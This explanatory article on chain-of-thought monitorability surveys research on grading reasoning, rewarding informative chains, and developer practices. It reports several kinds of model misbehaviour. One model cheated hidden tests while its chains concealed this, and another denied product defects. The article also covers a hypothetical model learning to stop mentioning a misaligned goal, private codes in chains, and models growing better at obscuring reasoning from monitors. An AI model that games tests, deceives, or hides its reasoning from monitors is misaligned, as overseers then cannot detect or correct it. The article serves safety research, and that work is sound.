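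Korbak and colleagues don't recommend a ban. They say a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorable chains if process supervision greatly improved the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend. They also warn that firmly committing to keep chains as they are now could rule out useful safety methods.

The risk depends largely on how much training pressure it takes to make chains of thought harder to monitor. OpenAI got some evidence on this by accident, when it discovered that some of the graders used to train several released models had been able to read the chains. The company found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have caused.

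The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the outputs. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those outputs and received a lower reward only for them. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the average reward and the general monitorability score hardly changed. The review estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

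OpenAI also ran experiments that put more outputs under such pressure, and the properties it measured didn't change much. But different properties may change at different speeds, and training a large commercial model involves far more reinforcement learning than most experiments on this question.

### Rewarding chains for being informative

Some rewards for the chain don't depend on whether it looks good. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each question, the model samples $n$ chains, each followed by an output. The program then calculates $p_{ik}$, the probability that output $i$ would have had after chain $k$, and gives chain $i$ the reward

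$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\mathrm{mean}(p_{i1}, \dots, p_{in})}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $p_{ii}$ is its probability after its own chain. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain than after the others, and zero if all the chains make it equally likely.

The four outputs for 16/64 show what this does and doesn't reward. Suppose the letter B has a probability of 0.94 and A has 0.02 after a chain that derives 1/4, and these values are swapped after the chain that derives 1/8.

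| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Divides correctly, writes B | +0.28 |
| Cancels the sixes, writes B | +0.28 |
| Divides correctly, writes A | −2.53 |
| Makes a false claim, writes A | +1.32 |

The output with the false claim earns the highest reward, because its chain predicts an unusual letter. The output whose letter contradicts its chain earns the lowest. The method caps the highest rewards in each group so that training concentrates on the least informative chains, which would reduce the lead of the output with the false claim. But the reward does not measure whether the steps are valid or the answer is right, so it would have to be combined with other rewards or used in a separate stage of training, as Anwar and colleagues propose.

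A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code in which harmless words signal what it will do next. To discourage this, the method limits how much training can change the model's outputs after a given chain. It therefore penalizes the model for giving a phrase a new meaning that leads to a different kind of output.

The limit leaves the model two ways to become more monitorable. It can behave as before and describe its behaviour more openly, or it can shift towards behaviour that its chains already describe accurately. Both happened in an experiment with a model that often cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and whose chains concealed this. A monitor that read only the chains tried to identify the cheating. The table also shows a comparison in which the model got a reward just for writing longer chains.

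| Measure (%) | Before | Informative chains | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Programs that solved the task | 11.2 | 48.6 | 26.5 |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The number of programs with undetected cheating fell from about 85 in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less. At the old detection rate, the number would still have fallen to about 26.

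Another model had learned to deny defects in a product. The method cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The method also helped with models whose chains had not been damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading a partial chain became between 5 and 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the response would be safe. This accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

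The evidence is weaker that the chains had more influence on the answers. On hard science questions, the share of chains in which some passage clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, which is within the margin of error. On the harmful requests, measured causal influence didn't improve, but the chains became more consistent with the answers, which is enough to help a monitor.

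Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought. Their method gives the model no feedback from a monitor, so training doesn't present a particular monitor to evade. Whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion remains to be tested.

### Private working and a submitted explanation

Another proposal is to separate the text people grade from the text they monitor. The model works on the problem in private, then submits an explanation with its answer. A checker grades only the explanation and the answer.

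This suits proofs and teaching. A pupil needs a valid explanation of why 16/64 is 1/4, and doesn't need to know whether the model first tried cancelling the sixes. The model can also make mistakes in its working, abandon an approach or mention a hint without losing any reward directly. If it then leaves the hint out of its explanation, an overseer may still find it in the working.

Splitting the working from the explanation doesn't make the explanation faithful. A model could get its answer from a hint and submit a flawless derivation, which would get full marks. An overseer could look for differences between the explanation and the working, but if the result became part of the reward, the working would be under the same pressure that the split is meant to avoid.

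The split also doesn't test whether the working is valid or complete. The private working is still trained only through the reward for the final answer, so it can leave out the real cause of an answer, as it did in Anthropic's experiments.

Grading the explanation can also change the working indirectly. Ordinary group-relative training gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a good grade for the explanation also reinforces the working before it. If safe-looking working tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, training reinforces both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies this as one of two ways that grading only the output can make chains less informative. The other is generalisation, in which a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write its working the same way.

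A developer can weaken the first effect by applying the explanation's grade only to the explanation's own tokens. PROOF-R1 does something similar with its logic puzzles, giving no advantage to the prose before the structured steps. Restricting the grade this way doesn't prevent the second effect, because the same model parameters produce both texts. The paper on output supervision proposes a remedy for each effect and reports better monitorability and task performance than with regular training.

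Developers can also shape the written reasoning without grading it. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers read chains of thought to find loopholes in their training tasks and then fix them, they may, over many training runs, select for models whose chains don't reveal such loopholes.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's practice is close to this split. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes that it has tried to maintain a rule against supervising the reasoning process. Pachocki's reason is that training that rewards only the results creates no direct incentive for the chain to conceal misaligned ideas. OpenAI hid the chains of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise them, and secondarily to stop others from training models on them.

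Hiding chains also has a drawback, because users can't report problems they never see. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to show the chains.

Other developers' practices have differed. DeepSeek rewarded R1's chains for staying in one language, which is a mild form of direct pressure. Anthropic accidentally exposed chains to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The review also notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on monitorable chains when assessing its models' risks.

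Leaving the reasoning ungraded is useful only while the reasoning remains informative. The evidence as of March 2026 was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this on request probably can't disguise its reasoning well either. The leading models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models succeeded less often when they reasoned for longer, and one small model's success rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

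Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity. And agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so they can no longer cleanly separate the private reasoning from the text they grade.

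OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied the first two causes. It found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain, which differs from the March result on the small model. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported the same trend in the British government's pre-release tests of models.
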